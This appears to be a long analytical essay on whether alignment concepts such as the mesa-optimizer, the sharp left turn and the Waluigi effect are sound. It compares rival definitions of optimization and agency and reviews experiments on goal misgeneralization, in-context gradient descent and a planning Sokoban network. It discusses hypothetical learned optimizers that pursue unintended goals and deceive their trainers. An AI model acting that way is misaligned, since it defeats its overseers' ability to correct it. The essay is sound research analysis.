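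According to the review, this agent's goals take a different form from whatever the loose collection was roughly aiming at. Gradient descent favours the agent because it scores better, and keeping the old aims does nothing to raise the score. The good behaviour developers saw earlier would then be a poor guide to what the agent will pursue.

This is better than the slogan because a critic can say which step might be wrong. The most doubtful step is the claim that the old aims don't influence the new ones. Gradient descent makes small changes to existing weights, so it has to build the agent out of what the network already contains. If developers are still scoring behaviour at that point, training will favour the agent only if it also behaves well. The mechanism therefore works only if the new aims differ from the old ones in ways that training doesn't expose.

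The reviewer presents this as a personal understanding of what some people at MIRI believe, offers no experiment, and admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well. The reviewer isn't sure why so many readers missed the mechanism. Perhaps the essay explained it badly, or intuitions about optimization don't come naturally to many people. Turner would presumably see these misreadings as evidence for his complaint, since people had adopted the phrase without the argument behind it.

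### A question researchers still ask

The mesa-optimizer has a different kind of support, because some interpretability researchers still use it to decide what to look for. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a presentation for the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say their objective is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They take the term and the analogy with evolution from the 2019 paper, and describe a small network that plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban as a concrete example.

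They also define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best one according to some criterion. The two researchers who looked for search at Conjecture in 2022 couldn't say exactly what it was. The newer definition may leave out some kinds of search that worried them, but it gives researchers something to check. This counts against the view that the term only ever confused people. It doesn't show that the original fears were right, and a reliable general test is still a research objective.

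### How imprecise concepts can help

Historians and philosophers of science have described several ways that researchers benefit from a concept they can't yet define. Each requires certain conditions, and the alignment concepts meet only some of them.

Temperature is the standard example of something people measured before they understood it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, asked how anyone could make a reliable thermometer without already having one to check it against. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman graduated his thermometers by his own standard. Makers needed a fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature, to mark on every instrument. But they needed a thermometer to find out whether water always boils at the same temperature. In 1776 the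 Royal Society appointed a committee to deal with the problem. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that even the best thermometers of the time gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit.

Chang calls the way out "epistemic iteration". The HPS Podcast's introduction to an interview with him describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using what is learned to correct it. Imperfect thermometers were good enough to show that the boiling point changes with air pressure. Once makers knew this, they could specify a pressure and mark their instruments more accurately. In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water and compared the temperature he calculated with a thermometer's reading. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his scale, halfway between melting ice and boiling water,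 a mercury thermometer read 38.6. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. Nobody could check this without a trustworthy thermometer, but he could still use the calculation to compare one liquid with another.

A defender of the mesa-optimizer concept can reasonably compare probes and small maze-solving networks to early thermometers. But thermometer makers could see when their instruments gave different readings, and they used those differences to work out what to fix. Researchers can improve a measurement this way only once they have readings that others can repeat.

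Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of molecular biology, argues that what researchers are investigating has to be vague, because they don't yet know what it is. In *Experimental Systems* (2004), he calls the objects of such research "epistemic things" and describes them as "blurred by definition". The instruments used to study them must be well defined. Once researchers understand an epistemic thing well enough, they may turn it into an instrument for studying something else.

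His best-known example comes from research on how cells make proteins. In the 1950s, biochemists working with extracts of rat liver noticed that a small RNA molecule picked up amino acids. They called it "soluble RNA", after the part of the extract where they found it. Biologists renamed it transfer RNA after it turned out to carry amino acids to the place where the cell assembles them into proteins. In the 1960s, they used it to help work out the genetic code.

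"Soluble RNA" is the kind of name McDermott recommended, because it describes how people found the molecule, not what it does. Wilhelm Johannsen was similarly cautious when he coined "gene" in 1909 for an unspecified "something" in reproductive cells. "Mesa-optimizer", by contrast, describes what the unknown thing does before anyone has found it. Rheinberger's argument therefore supports asking what algorithm a network runs more than it supports calling that algorithm an optimizer in advance. It also assumes that researchers have definite instruments, and in 2019 they had very few for large networks.

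Other defenses concern cooperation between fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, the historian Ilana Löwy argued in 1992 that a concept may be fairly well defined within each group that uses it and still look vague overall, or at the boundaries between fields. In immunology, for example, transplant researchers study why bodies reject some grafts, while autoimmune disease researchers use different methods to study why a body attacks its own tissue. The idea of a "self" that the body recognises and protects lets people see both as versions of one problem, so a result in one field may help in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* calls this self a "fecund metaphor" that integrates a diverse discipline. *Singular Selves*, a volume on the history and current debates of immunology, similarly says that the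 notion of an immune system brought together scientists from distinct fields.

Yet the same encyclopedia entry concedes that how the body tells self from non-self remains elusive. *The immunological self* argues that theories of this kind work only as vague metaphors and can't tell biologists what counts as one organism. The shared word may not be necessary, since Fagan (2023), in *Immunology and Population Health*, observes that immunologists regularly and effectively work with clinicians and population health researchers despite having distinct concepts and terminology.

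Löwy's point supports the alignment concepts only if each group that uses a concept has its own workable version of it. People who study small game-playing networks arguably have a workable version of the mesa-optimizer. It is harder to name a group that had one for the sharp left turn.

Alves Neto (2020), in *Biological Lineages in Philosophical Focus*, makes a related case for "lineage", which biologists use for a line of descent among genes, cells, organisms or other biological entities. She accepts that the concept's imprecision may harm communication and reasoning, but thinks it also helps biologists combine their work. For instance, researchers who trace how a body's cells descend from a fertilized egg can borrow methods for reconstructing the family trees of species, because both tasks involve studying descent.

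"Lineage" is imprecise because it has one very general meaning, which lets people share methods. The definitions of "Waluigi effect" conflict, so its imprecision doesn't help people share methods.

Some statistical evidence suggests that imprecision brings fields together. Pence's *Putting Ambiguity to Work* cites a study by Peter McMahan and James Evans, who found that ambiguity in a paper's abstract predicted slightly more engagement across disciplines. But a misleading word that is easy to adopt could have the same effect, so the finding can't be used to tell a useful concept from a merely popular one.

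A concept's purpose matters more. In *How Are Biology Concepts Used and Transformed?*, Brigandt discusses "evolutionary novelty", which refers to traits that are new in kind, such as the limbs that evolved from fish fins. Biologists can't agree on a definition. The digits of limbs once looked completely new, but researchers have since used patterns of gene activity to argue that digits have counterparts in fish fins. Brigandt thinks this disagreement does little harm, because biologists use the concept to identify what they need to explain, and they can explain how digits arose without deciding whether digits are really novel. He says they would need a precise definition if their aim were to classify traits.

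The same distinction applies to the term "mesa-optimizer". A researcher can use it to group questions, such as how a network chooses its actions and whether it represents a goal, without settling the definition. But anyone who concludes that a particular model will deceive its trainers because it is a mesa-optimizer is classifying the model, and needs a definition that other people can apply.

### When is an idea merely early?

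The obvious objection is that defenders of any failed idea can say the right tools don't exist yet.

A recent dispute in neuroscience shows how hard this is to answer. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend saying that brain activity "represents" things in *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*. Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes, but scientists say that the cells represent only light. Nobody has a settled rule for such decisions. The two philosophers reply that nobody knows yet what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like, so researchers must put up with ambiguity if they are to continue at all. They don't excuse every use of the word, and they reject using it purely for professional gain. A reader asked in a comment how scientists would recognise success if the goal remains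 unspecified.

The sociologist Max Weber had a similar worry, according to Strunz (2011) in *Is conceptual vagueness an asset?* He thought that very broad concepts tempt researchers to believe they can explain everything, and then explain nothing. Strunz himself thinks the right balance between vagueness and precision depends on the research. His own subject, resilience, also shows that vagueness isn't always an early stage, because a concept can get vaguer as it becomes popular, and better instruments won't necessarily reverse this. Ecologists introduced resilience in 1973 as a purely descriptive concept, and one later definition measured it by how fast a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. As the idea spread to the study of societies, it acquired many more meanings, and some people began to use it for what they thought desirable.

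A defender of an unproven concept can answer the objection by naming the missing tool and saying what it would show if the idea were right and what it would show if the idea were wrong. The defender has to make these predictions before the tool exists, since otherwise they can adjust the claim to fit the results.

The mesa-optimizer concept meets this standard fairly well. The missing tool is a reliable way to read a network's algorithm from its weights and internal signals. If the idea is right, the tool should reveal a process that compares options by some criterion, and changing the criterion should change what the model pursues. If researchers used the tool on many capable models and found only collections of habits, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

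The reviewer's account of the sharp left turn could also meet the standard, though the reviewer doesn't spell out a test. Researchers would need a tool to identify a network's goals at many points during training. If the account is right, the tool should show a loose collection of methods giving way to a more unified one, with goals that no one would have predicted from the network's earlier behavior. Soares's statement of what would change his mind is too vague to serve as such a test.

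Of the three concepts, the Waluigi effect fits this view least well, because researchers could already test part of it in 2023. To find out whether training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, they needed a model from before and after the training, a set of prompts and a way to score the answers. Researchers need better interpretability tools only to test the stronger claim, that an opposite character already exists inside the model.

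### Where the three views part

The three views differ on whether people can come to agree on which cases fit the concepts. If the concepts sustained confusion, learning more about the networks won't bring agreement. If the intuitions were sound, agreement should improve as the tools do, as it did for thermometers. The charge of misdirected effort could be true in either case.

They also differ on whether later findings match the original claim or a weaker one. A network that searches for good moves in a puzzle may satisfy the 2019 definition, but people adopted the term because they feared models with unintended goals that might deceive their trainers. A defender can call the network a first confirmation, and a critic can reply that the claim was weakened to fit the evidence and that, under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, the weaker version needs new data. Someone who thinks the effort was misdirected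 will ask whether researchers would have found the same network without the concept.

A third disagreement is about whether long delays are normal for good concepts. For temperature, more than 80 years passed between Halley's complaint and the Royal Society's committee, while the oldest of the three alignment concepts dates from 2019. But temperature is famous because it succeeded, so a fair comparison must include vague ideas that people waited for and eventually gave up. Even if delays are normal, the hours people spend in the meantime are still a drawback.

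The views differ on whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome. Critics can fairly blame people who ignored early warning signs, such as definitions that varied from one writer to the next. If there were no such signs, working on the concepts was a reasonable bet, even if it turns out badly. The defenders' argument also requires that people could have told a sound intuition from an empty one at the time. Otherwise, the success of one vague concept gives little reason to be patient with the next.

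## Can an optimizer inside a neural network be defined?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so two networks could respond identically to every input even though only one is an optimizer.

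Whether a network searches internally matters because it can affect how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations. A network that computes its actions by searching for whatever serves its objective can still do so there, whereas habits that training has tuned to familiar situations are presumably more likely to simply fail.

The definition depends on what "searching" and "explicitly represented" mean, and the paper doesn't settle either. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues conceded that "there is no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'" when they discussed which tasks might produce mesa-optimizers. Without a precise definition or good tools for reading networks, it was hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer. In a footnote, they also acknowledged assuming that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they weren't sure that search was necessary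 or sufficient for one.

### Five simple systems

The definition correctly excludes objects that are merely useful for something. The paper's own example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm, since the person who designed it did the searching.

A lookup table stores a separate answer for every input, so Hubinger and his co-authors say it can never be a mesa-optimizer. But a table that stored the move a strong chess program would make in every position would play exactly as well as the program. Anyone who worries about what a system does, regardless of how it works inside, will find the definition too narrow here. A defender can reply that no real network has room for such a table, which is why Hubinger and his co-authors expected a network that learned to play chess well to learn something like search.

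Linear regression fits a straight line to data. Making a prediction with the finished line takes only multiplication and addition, so the line isn't an optimizer, although the program that fitted it may be. A network that receives a set of points and outputs the line that fits them best is harder to classify. It could use a standard formula that gives the line with the smallest total squared error in one calculation, without comparing any candidate lines. The network would then reliably produce the best option by a definite criterion, but it would hardly be searching. Two people who knew everything it computed could still disagree about whether it was an optimizer.

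A thermostat represents its target temperature and compares each reading with it. It then switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule, which most people wouldn't call a search. But someone could describe the thermostat as choosing whichever of two options brings the room closer to the target, and the definition doesn't set a minimum number of options.

A chess engine is clearly an optimizer if it generates possible moves, looks ahead from each one and scores the resulting positions. It isn't a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote the search. The definition also covers searches that no one considers dangerous. A network that briefly searched once for a rhyme, and otherwise relied on learned patterns, would seem to qualify.

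### Four rival definitions

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers a definition that doesn't require looking for an optimizer. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A tree also qualifies, because it can grow back after someone cuts it down to the base. A satellite doesn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

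Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it can still reach the same answer. Flint says this works for any new guess, but with a guess of −1 the code in the essay settles on minus the square root of two. The mistake barely affects the definition, and anyone could find it by running the program, which is an advantage of defining optimization by how a system responds to disturbance.

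The drawback is that the definition applies to whole systems, so a robot moving a ball forms one optimizing system with the ball and the valley. Flint recommends not asking which part does the optimizing, since a person's liver is necessary for earning money but isn't trying to earn any. Flint does distinguish the robot from the ball, because a tiny change to the robot's memory can give it a different target, while no tiny change will make a ball roll somewhere else. But a network that recognises faces isn't an optimizing system under this definition, and for a network that controls something, the definition does little to settle whether the optimizer is inside the network.

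Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a way to decide from behavior alone. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict it. An observer can describe any system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. If both descriptions are equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule gives

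*P*(agent | behavior) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible agents, and *D* is the same average over the possible devices.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. Under the device description, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. Under the agent description, it headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device description. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

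The result depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but like an agent if the observer assumed that they sometimes do. Orseau and his co-authors accept this and call the probability subjective. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because it is about equally simple to describe as an agent or as a device. They also say there is a strong case for describing the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo as an agent, even when it plays without the program's tree search. Nobody could classify that network under the 2019 definition without knowing what it computes.

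*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. Someone who considers only what a system actually does can mistake luck for purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse is an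 agent if it switches to choosing left.

A thermostat fails the test because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have adapted, though, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together. Kenton and his co-authors reach the same conclusion about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The weights no longer change after training, so the network generally isn't an agent, but the training process is. This is a problem for the concept of a mesa-optimizer, which was supposed to be an optimizer in its own right after training. A trained network could still pass if it noticed that its actions had different effects and worked out a new plan without any change to its weights.

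The newest of the four gives a score instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett. They first choose a goal. For every level of success at that goal, they construct the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. Then they find which of these models best predicts the system's actions, and subtract what random guessing would achieve. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

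MEG = max E[ln *p*(action)] − ln(1/*n*),

where *p*(action) is the probability that a model gave to the action the system took, E is the average over situations, and the maximum is over the models. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score is 0 for a system that acts at random, and for any goal the system can't affect.

### Two tests on one mouse

MacDermott and his co-authors also use a mouse to illustrate their measure, but without ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see where it is. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is at its maximum of ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is −0.50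 + 0.69 = 0.19.

To apply Kenton's test to the same mouse, suppose an experimenter swaps the controls, so that choosing left moves the mouse right. One kind of mouse can't learn and follows a fixed rule, such as "choose the side where the cheese is". Another kind learns from repeated trials which choice now gets the cheese.

| Mouse | Score before the swap (MacDermott and colleagues) | Adapts after the swap (Kenton and colleagues) |
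|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | No |
| Learns, always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | Yes |
| Learns, reaches the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | Yes |
| Chooses at random, can't learn | 0 | No |

The two methods give the same result for the random mouse but different results for the first one. The mouse with the highest score can fail Kenton's test while a clumsier mouse passes it. Measuring the fixed mouse again after the swap doesn't help, because it still scores 0.69 even though it now misses the cheese every time. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as predictable as one that always finds it. MacDermott and his co-authors mention that they could give such behavior a negative score, and that checking how a system responds to changes, as Kenton's group did, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

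The 2019 definition sorts the mice in a third way. The first mouse isn't an optimizer, because its fixed rule is a lookup table with two entries. Whether the second mouse is one depends on how it learns. The definitions disagree even when a mouse's behavior is completely known.

The result of each behavioral test also depends on choices made by the person applying it. In Kenton's test, that person decides how to represent the system and whether to include the process that created it. In MacDermott's, they choose which outcomes to measure. If the outcome is the system's own output, any system that always gives the same response to the same input can get the maximum score, so MacDermott and coauthors say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful.

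### Goal misgeneralization as a substitute

Other researchers set aside the question of what happens inside the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The player starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin gives the only reward. Langosco's group trained agents on these levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

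The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end, where the coin had always been, rather than simply moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and continued right all 114 times it got there. The training method also has a second component, the critic, that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it would be misleading to talk about the goal of the whole system.

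The researchers also nearly reproduced the 2019 paper's hypothetical agent that was trained on red doors. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give exact success rates for their own version of the coin experiment. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 more. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that just moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers think the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. They wrote the paper to promote a proprietary remedy. After a person had chosen between two candidate goals and the agent had trained further, it got the coin in 71.70% of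 levels. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Langosco's group, which used a different baseline.

Researchers could do these experiments in 2021 because they had dropped the claim about internal search. Other people could repeat the experiments, and the prediction would clearly have failed if the agents had gone to the coin. The experiments also suggested remedies. In Langosco's experiments, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level.

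But the original worry included deception as well as going to the wrong place. An agent that has learned to press "right" and dodge obstacles has no reason to deceive anyone. If it planned its route to some objective, people would have more reason to ask what else it might plan. The CoinRun results don't show which kind of agent was trained. Langosco and his co-authors state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. For instance, a mesa-optimizer could pursue the right objective by bad means.

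They also didn't fully avoid the problem of definition. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and Orseau's method rates the behavior as more probable for an agent than for a device. This worked in a small grid. A simulated agent that kept walking to where the goal used to be got a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, while one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere got 0.07. The researchers admit that in larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable and it is hard to say in advance how probable each possible goal is. In CoinRun, they relied on their own judgment that the agent was moving right on purpose, supported by the experiment with the wall.

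### What would settle the question

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its definition of "functional agency" on Kenton's test and notes that people are still discussing the precise conditions for AI agency. Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency, says that the terminology of optimization hasn't settled. One of its approaches, *Order-theoretic optimization*, ranks a system's states from lower to higher and, like Flint's, allows a system to be optimizing without containing an optimizer. The group says on another undated page, *Defining optimization*, that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. It adds that even a good definition may not be enough to decide real cases.

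This last point separates two problems that the 2019 paper faced together. Researchers could test the definitions on programs they wrote themselves, without waiting for better tools to read networks. They could write a few dozen, including lookup tables, fixed rules, formulas that give the best answer in one step and planners that search, and make some of them behave identically. People who accept the same definition would then classify the programs with the full code in front of them, so any disagreement could only come from the definition.

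To show that the definition is useful, the experimenters would need to go beyond agreement and test whether the programs classified as optimizers keep pursuing their objectives in unfamiliar situations where the others fail. The 2019 paper's argument for why search matters implies that they should. If MacDermott's score or Kenton's test predicted this equally well, looking for search would not improve the prediction. The definitions might also predict different things, with one showing which programs adapt to a change and another showing which can be given a new goal. Researchers could then define each property separately, and "optimizer" would be a poor name for any of them.

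## Has an optimizer been found inside a trained network?

Researchers have reported mesa-optimizers in two kinds of network. One fits a small statistical model to the numbers in its prompt, and the other plans moves in a puzzle game. Both reports use the term from the 2019 paper, but for different things, and only the second describes anything like an agent with a goal.

### Networks that fit a model to their prompt

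Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues proposed that some transformers do this by carrying out gradient descent as they process the prompt.

Researchers trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each item was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some random noise. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing one and had to infer the rule from the earlier items.

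Write *s*₁, *s*₂, ... for the items and Φ for an estimate of the rule. The error of that estimate on the sequence so far is

*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*s*ᵢ₊₁ − Φ*s*ᵢ‖².

Suppose the items are single numbers, 8, 4 and 2, so the right rule is to multiply by 0.5. One step of gradient descent from Φ = 0, with a step size of 0.01, gives Φ = 0.01 × (8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 0.4. The prediction for the next item is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, but the correct value is 1. A second step gives Φ = 0.48 and a prediction of 0.96.

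Another way to calculate the first prediction, without working out Φ, is to multiply each earlier item by the current one, use the result to weight the item that came next, and add everything up: 0.01 × [(8 × 2) × 4 + (4 × 2) × 2] = 0.8. Attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions, do something very similar. von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified version, called linear attention, can take exactly one gradient step per layer with the right weights. A stack of such layers can get close to the best-fitting rule.

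Ordinary training produced nearly those weights in networks with a single linear attention layer. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. As sequences got longer, the errors of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly like those of the proposed algorithm run for three and seven steps, respectively. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to match the transformers, but different algorithms can produce similar errors.

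A characteristic mistake also supports their account. The algorithm needs each item stored together with the one before it, and the first layer of the trained transformers had learned to make these pairs. On a regression problem, in which questions and answers alternate, the transformers could use the examples but did worse than they might have. The researchers traced this to the pairing, which links each answer to the next, unrelated question as well as to its own.

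All of this happened on artificial sequences, which the researchers describe as far from language. They say the phenomenon still needs study outside this controlled setting.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training produces such an algorithm in one layer of linear attention under three conditions. The rule must have a simple diagonal form, the network's starting weights must have a similar pattern, and the first item of each sequence must come from a suitable distribution. Independent numbers with an average of zero are usually enough for the last condition. The trained network then takes one gradient step from zero.

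That step may not be very useful. If the first items follow a normal distribution, the network's predictions average a fifth of the correct value, however long the prompt is. If every sequence starts with a list of ones, training doesn't generally lead to ordinary gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold for more complex models.

A single gradient step hardly counts as search under the 2019 definition, because the network computes one weighted sum and compares no alternatives. Several layers that improve an estimate step by step come closer to meeting the definition. But many people who worry about mesa-optimizers would object that neither is the dangerous kind. A program that minimizes (*x*² − 2)² to find the square root of two is also an optimizer, and it is harmless because its calculation doesn't include the effects of its answer on the world.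 A network that fits a rule to its prompt is harmless for the same reason. Its objective is also almost the same as its training objective, since both favor accurate predictions of the next item.

This is a good reason not to treat these experiments as evidence for the rest of the argument about deception. The word "optimizer" can still apply, because a definition that excluded it on these grounds would also exclude gradient descent.

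### A network that plans its moves

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make a level impossible to solve. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 with every step. It had no built-in planning algorithm or model of how the game works.

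The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly. It runs through three layers three times before each move and carries its internal signals over to the next move. When researchers gave it more time to compute, by showing it the opening position ten times before letting it move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues said in their ICLR talk that the agent had also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time before it pushes a box.

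Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already used probes to find plans inside a network of this type and shown that changing the plans changed what the agent did. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues concluded from the way the plans formed that the algorithm strongly resembled a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues then looked for the weights that implement the algorithm.

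The network's internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the level. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59, which they named path channels, hold parts of a plan. A high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice therefore appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes that will pass through the same square in different directions.

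To test these labels, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current position. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different next step, which worked 88.1% of the time.

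The network builds its plans with kernels, small blocks of weights that update the number on each square using the numbers on neighboring squares. Some kernels mark the first few squares of a path next to the agent, the boxes and the targets. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the paths meet. Other kernels let a path turn, but they have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

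Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. When a path reaches a dead end, the plan-extension kernels carry these numbers back along it. This erases the path's last few squares and lets another route form. In one level, the path from the target took the wrong branch at a fork and ran into a wall. Negative numbers spread back along it, and a path then grew along the other branch. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

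The network also has a way to choose between routes. When two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and soon only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the one that happened to have slightly stronger activations suppressed the other within two steps. After the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

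The researchers then checked four more networks trained the same way from different random starting weights. Using an automatic labeling method, they found path channels in all four, and the plan-extension kernels looked similar. They also report the mutual suppression in these networks, though it was clearer in some than in others. The figures for erasing channels come only from the main network.

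The researchers don't know what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, or why a tiny change to an obstacle sometimes changes its plan. They also studied only one type of network, and others might learn a different algorithm.

### Does the Sokoban network have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the algorithm "planning-like" in the paper's abstract, but in the discussion they claim that the network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They repeat the claim in the talk and say that the network has "sort of a value function", meaning something that estimates how good each option is.

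The network clearly does something like search. It develops several possible routes, drops those that fail, and selects between those that conflict. But the 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The network does represent the target squares, and routes that connect to them gain strength. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore liken the numbers in the path channels to estimates of how good each move would be. But the numbers don't record how long a route is, even though training penalized every step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow one square at a time, so the shorter one tends to be complete first. To show this, they gave the network two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long. It chose the longer route when both needed two more squares, but the shorter one when the longer route needed three.

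The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how the network plans. A strict reader of the definition could say that the network has no explicit objective, because it never scores a finished route. A more lenient reader could say that it explicitly represents the goal of getting boxes to targets, and that only its preference for speed is implicit. They would be disagreeing about terminology, but they could identify exactly which part of the definition they disagree on, which was rarely possible in earlier arguments about mesa-optimizers.

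The lenient reading would be more convincing if researchers could edit the network so that a different kind of square attracted the paths, and the rest of the planner then delivered boxes there. They would then have separated the goal from the search. The interventions described above changed particular moves or plans, which is easier.

The network's criterion for choosing routes differs from the reward it was trained on, which is a small example of something the 2019 paper predicted. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. We can also learn little about deception from this network, because the plans they found concern only where to move and which boxes to push.

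### Chess and language models

Researchers know less about how chess networks choose their moves. A 2024 study by Erik Jenner and others found internal evidence that a superhuman chess network looks a few steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such studies describe particular mechanisms, not the whole algorithm. A network could take account of a likely later move without comparing many possible lines of play.

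For language models, the main difficulty is telling planning apart from predictability. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

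One of their tests asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over the more common "a", the model has to factor in the word "accountant" before writing it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

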